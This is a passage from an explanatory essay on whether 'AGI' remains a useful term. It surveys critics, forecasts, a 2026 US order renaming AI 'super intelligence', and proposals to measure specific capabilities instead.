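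Most of these examples concern AI research in general. The image-recognition software was narrow AI, and researchers were chasing top scores long before anyone launched a chatbot. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't compare projects that aim at AGI with similar projects that don't, which would be needed to show that aiming at AGI makes the traps worse. Their strongest points are the illusion of consensus and generality debt, because both follow directly from the vagueness of the word "general".

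### Many specific goals, or one better definition?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state their goals very specifically, pursue many goals by many routes, and give more communities and disciplines a say in choosing those goals. For example, the field could spread computing power across different projects instead of devoting most of it to AGI.

The history of deep learning supports funding several approaches, since a field that backs only one may have picked the wrong one. But some research works only on a large scale. If a useful model takes 500 units of computing power and a country has 1,000, dividing them equally among a hundred projects would leave each with 10, too few to produce the model.

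Their call for specific goals also seems to conflict with their complaint about benchmarks, because a benchmark is about as specific as a goal can be. The two are compatible if researchers say what a benchmark is meant to measure and check that it does. For instance, a high score on a medical exam is worth pursuing only if systems that score well also give patients good advice.

An obvious reply to all this is to keep AGI as a goal and define it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out. They see Morris and colleagues' levels as a serious attempt, because each level could be linked to specific risks, much as the standard levels of driving automation guide rules for cars. They give three reasons for rejecting the idea anyway:

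- People often want AGI as a goal because it offers a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals.
- "Intelligence" and "generality" sound so promising that even a careful definition would feed the hype.
- Technology should aim to benefit people, and those who pursue AGI often lose sight of that.

The worry about hype is the most convincing, since a researcher who defines AGI carefully can't control how an advertiser uses the term. The appeal to human benefit is weaker. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that if the field must have one overarching goal, it should be "supporting and benefiting human beings", but this is vaguer than AGI. OpenAI could adopt it without changing anything, since it already says that AGI should benefit everyone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that there are well-established ways to check whether a technology meets its users'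 needs. Those checks work for a particular product, but they don't show whether a laboratory should work on cancer or on translation.

### The day after a declaration

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticizing AI hype, deny that AGI would be a milestone. They wrote *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology, after OpenAI's release of its o3 model revived the debate over whether AGI already existed. If AGI is so momentous, they ask, shouldn't it be obvious when somebody has built it? They argue that a company's announcement of AGI would be "not an actionable event", with no implications for businesses, developers, policymakers or safety. According to the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary of their view, AI's effects will depend on its long-term spread through society rather than on sudden breakthroughs.

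The morning after a company announced AGI, a hospital would still have the same records system, privacy rules and nurses. Even if the new system were useful, the hospital would have to connect it to the records, find out where it makes mistakes and decide who checks its work. A slightly weaker system announced under another name would need the same preparation.

Declaring that AGI had been achieved could have had immediate consequences under OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft, but only because the companies had tied money to the term. A more serious difficulty is that some effects don't depend on customers. A company that built a system able to do AI research could run thousands of copies on its own research that night. A system that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus would be a threat as soon as one such person had access to it.

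These cases count against the essay's subtitle, which denies that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, but much less against its title. A system might be able to help make a virus long before it could do most office jobs, or it might do most office jobs and be little help with viruses. In either case, people would need to know about the particular ability, and knowing whether the system was AGI would add little.

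### Who gains from the vagueness?

In *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender (2025) call AGI "a vague signifier" for a technology that will somehow bring endless abundance. They suspect that the term is vague for a reason, and argue that most definitions suit the financial interests of the organizations trying to build AGI or the beliefs of fringe movements. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has said it wants to build AGI, admitted he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it.

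Hanna and Bender think the term "AGI" inspires awe, as "AI" did before marketers overused it, and that this awe helps to excuse present harms. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said people shouldn't worry about the emissions from AI systems because AGI would solve climate change. Since he didn't specify which machine would do this or when, nobody can show that he was wrong. Hanna and Bender advise anyone who hears such a promise to ask what problems the speaker wants to hide. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that people who warn of catastrophe help support the same picture of an all-powerful machine.

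Goertzel's account of the early years partly supports Hanna and Bender, since he hoped the name would attract money and collaborators. But a claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it, as when a drug company says that its drug works. Hanna and Bender also describe chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words. That describes their early training, but not the freelance projects they can now complete. Their criticism is more useful as advice to ask anyone promising AGI what result would make them admit they had failed to build it.

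### An essentially contested concept

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts are "essentially contested", meaning that people will never stop disputing their proper use because applying them involves a value judgment. For example, two museum visitors can agree on who made an object, when, and from what materials, and still disagree about whether it is art.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, published in June 2026 by the business researcher J. E. Aguilera Briones, applies this idea to AGI. Calling something intelligent expresses approval as well as describing it. Intelligence also has many parts, new cases can change how people use the word, and people who use it one way know that others dispute their usage. Aguilera Briones claims only a partial fit, because Gallie also required the rivals to agree on a shared example. The human mind seems the obvious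 example of general intelligence, but LeCun denies that human intelligence is general. Even a partial fit suggests that better evidence about what machines can do won't end the argument by itself.

Aguilera Briones therefore proposes a procedure for judging claims about AGI instead of another definition. It has four main parts:

- Group the existing definitions by what they count as an achievement. The groups are performing tasks, replacing paid labor, reaching a level on a scale of capabilities, having a certain profile of mental abilities, and learning efficiently. People who reject yes-or-no verdicts on AGI form a group of their own.
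- Score each group on five criteria for how well its definitions could settle a public dispute.
- Record who wrote each definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it.
- Take a particular claim and see which definitions support it.

Aguilera Briones tried this on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the definitions based on performing tasks, not under those based on levels, mental profiles or learning efficiency. The economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing workers, and the remaining group yielded no verdict.

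The evidence came from 2024 and 2025, so the results may differ for Astra. One person chose the definitions, did the scoring and ran the trial. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that others need to repeat the scoring before anyone can call the procedure validated.

The record of who controls a definition is probably the most useful part. Suppose a country passes a law that requires a license for any AGI, and copies its definition of AGI from an American company. If the company can revise the definition or decide whether a system meets it, the company largely determines when the law applies. Aguilera Briones calls a country's ability to challenge and revise the definitions it imports "definitional sovereignty."

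Lawmakers can sometimes set a clear threshold for a disputed idea. Many countries treat people as adults at 18, even though nobody has settled what maturity is. This works because legislatures have the authority to choose the number and age is easy to check. For AGI, no institution has comparable authority, and no measurement is as simple as age. Aguilera Briones's procedure helps more with authority than with measurement.

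### Driving to the Bay Area

In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defended vague goals by comparing AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone driving there from far away doesn't need to know exactly where its borders are, because they matter only on arrival.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, agrees that this was once true of AGI. She calls the concept a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single point at the center. When people began using the term in the early 2000s, AI systems were narrow, and a vague word was good enough to point toward something far more capable. People could also expect AI to improve smoothly, perhaps from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a human. In that case, it would have met all the definitions of AGI at about the same time.

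The abilities of AI systems turned out to be very uneven, so a system can meet one definition of AGI years before it meets another. Toner thinks today's best systems already meet some definitions but not others. Serious people said that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others put it a decade or more away. One person may use "AGI" for OpenAI's o3 with a few tools, and another for an AI that could run civilization without people. She thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways.

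Irving's comparison can account for this. San Jose and San Francisco are both in the Bay Area, about 50 miles apart. The difference hardly matters to a driver leaving New York, but a driver who has reached San Jose needs to know which city is the destination. So which of them is right about AGI today depends on how far apart the definitions are compared with how far AI still has to go.

### What forecasts reveal

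Forecasts give a rough measure of that distance, because forecasters have given dates for several definitions. The table includes Legg's forecast for minimal AGI, the July 2026 forecasts for two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, and forecasts from a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. The two oldest figures come from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, as reported in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*.

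| Forecast | What machines must be able to do | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | The cognitive tasks most people typically perform | 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass a short list of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Pass harder tests, including a physical one | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, all tasks | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
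| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, all jobs | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |

At face value, the table supports Toner. The easiest definitions are about two years from being met and the institute's is more than twenty, so the gap between them is much longer than the wait for the easiest. Someone who expects "AGI by 2028" and someone who expects "AGI by 2050" might agree about what machines will be able to do in every year between.

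But these forecasts come from different people, some of whom are more optimistic than others. The two Metaculus forecasts make a fairer comparison because they come from the same site at the same time, and their dates are only about four years apart. The institute's date also assumes that most of its panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the panel's median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. If half of that chance falls before 2050, the probability of AGI by then is only about 40%. This figure is rough because medians from a group don't combine exactly.

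The AI Impacts survey gives an even clearer reason not to trust such gaps, because a large part of the gap it found comes from the wording of the questions rather than from any difference between the machines. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every job. The date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet the researchers' estimates put it 69 years later. Slow adoption can't explain this, because both questions were about what would be feasible. Perhaps the word "job" reminded people of difficulties that "task" did not.

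The number of years between the definitions is therefore uncertain, but even four years is a long time for a student choosing a degree or a government planning a budget. Toner is right that "AGI" is no longer specific enough on its own for these people. Irving's defense still holds for someone who only means that AI will become much more capable and general than it is now.

### A new name with the same definition

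People can learn little about a technology from its name, as a recent US government order shows. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but changes no statute and imposes no duties on private companies.

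For now, "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives the definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set. This includes systems as simple as a spam filter in a federal office, which the order relabeled without changing how it works.

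Trump wanted the change because of how the words sound. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he told the United Nations that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". About 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence", and the order cites no other consultation.

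The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new definition for Congress. It does not say whether the proposal has to be public, and apparently no one had reported its publication by the end of November. Only Congress can change the statutory definition. If it did, the laws that rely on that definition could apply to different products.

In late November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what public companies tell investors, would soon require the new term. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that neither the White House nor the commission immediately gave details, and that a binding rule could face a free-speech challenge.

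The order also undermines one of Toner's suggestions. She recommended "superintelligence" as a simple word for AI far beyond today's, because such systems were still distant enough for a vague term to be helpful. A reply on the forum LessWrong, in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, objected that superintelligence might not be far away in some fields. US agencies now use nearly the same word for all AI, and Musk says superintelligence has already arrived, so replacing one vague word with another helps for a few years at best.

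### What could replace it?

Toner's main suggestion is to name the particular development that would change things and explain why. She gives four examples:

- AI research that needs no people, which could make progress much faster
- AI that adapts as well as people do, which could cause huge and permanent job losses
- AI that can supply its own energy and chips, and so no longer needs people
- AI that is conscious or deserves moral consideration for some other reason, which should change how people treat it

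A listener learns what to worry about from each of these, but not from "AGI". Some are easier to check than others. A company can count how often people have to step in during its research, but there is no accepted test for consciousness. "Adapts as well as people do" has most of the same difficulties as "AGI", since it is close to ARC Prize's definition of AGI and to the superhuman adaptable intelligence that LeCun and his coauthors proposed.

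Specific claims are also riskier to make, because they can turn out to be wrong. The LessWrong reply counts this as an advantage but admits that people don't normally like to reason that way.

The best measure depends on the decision that somebody has to make:

| Decision | What to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a model that might help attackers | Success at stated hacking or biology tasks, with a limit set in advance | The tests may miss a new kind of attack |
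| Whether to pay for retraining | Jobs and wages in the affected occupations | The figures arrive after people have lost work |
| Whether AI is speeding up its own development | The share of research done without human help | The companies usually do the measuring |

Judging AI by its measured effects fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will change society as it spreads. This works well for problems that a government can correct afterwards, but waiting for an epidemic before deciding that a model could provide too much information about viruses would be reckless. Effects can also be hard to see in the usual statistics. Toner reports that some people who have thought hard about the subject expect enormous changes that might not produce unusual economic figures, so she prefers signs such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year.

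Companies and governments already base some safety commitments on specific capabilities. On the day Trump signed the order, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary safety agreement. According to Arnold & Porter, it calls for companies to monitor what their models can do in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and for independent auditors to check their controls. The agreement's title includes "Super Intelligence", but an auditor can check whether a model helps with chemical weapons without deciding whether it is superintelligent or AGI.

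A list of named capabilities can leave out something important, because people can list only the abilities they think of. Twenty narrow programs could also pass twenty tests between them without any being able to do a twenty-first task. A single system that passed all twenty would be more likely to manage another task, including one nobody had thought to test. People who drop the word "AGI" would still need to measure how broad a system's abilities are, for example by regularly giving it tasks its developers have never seen.
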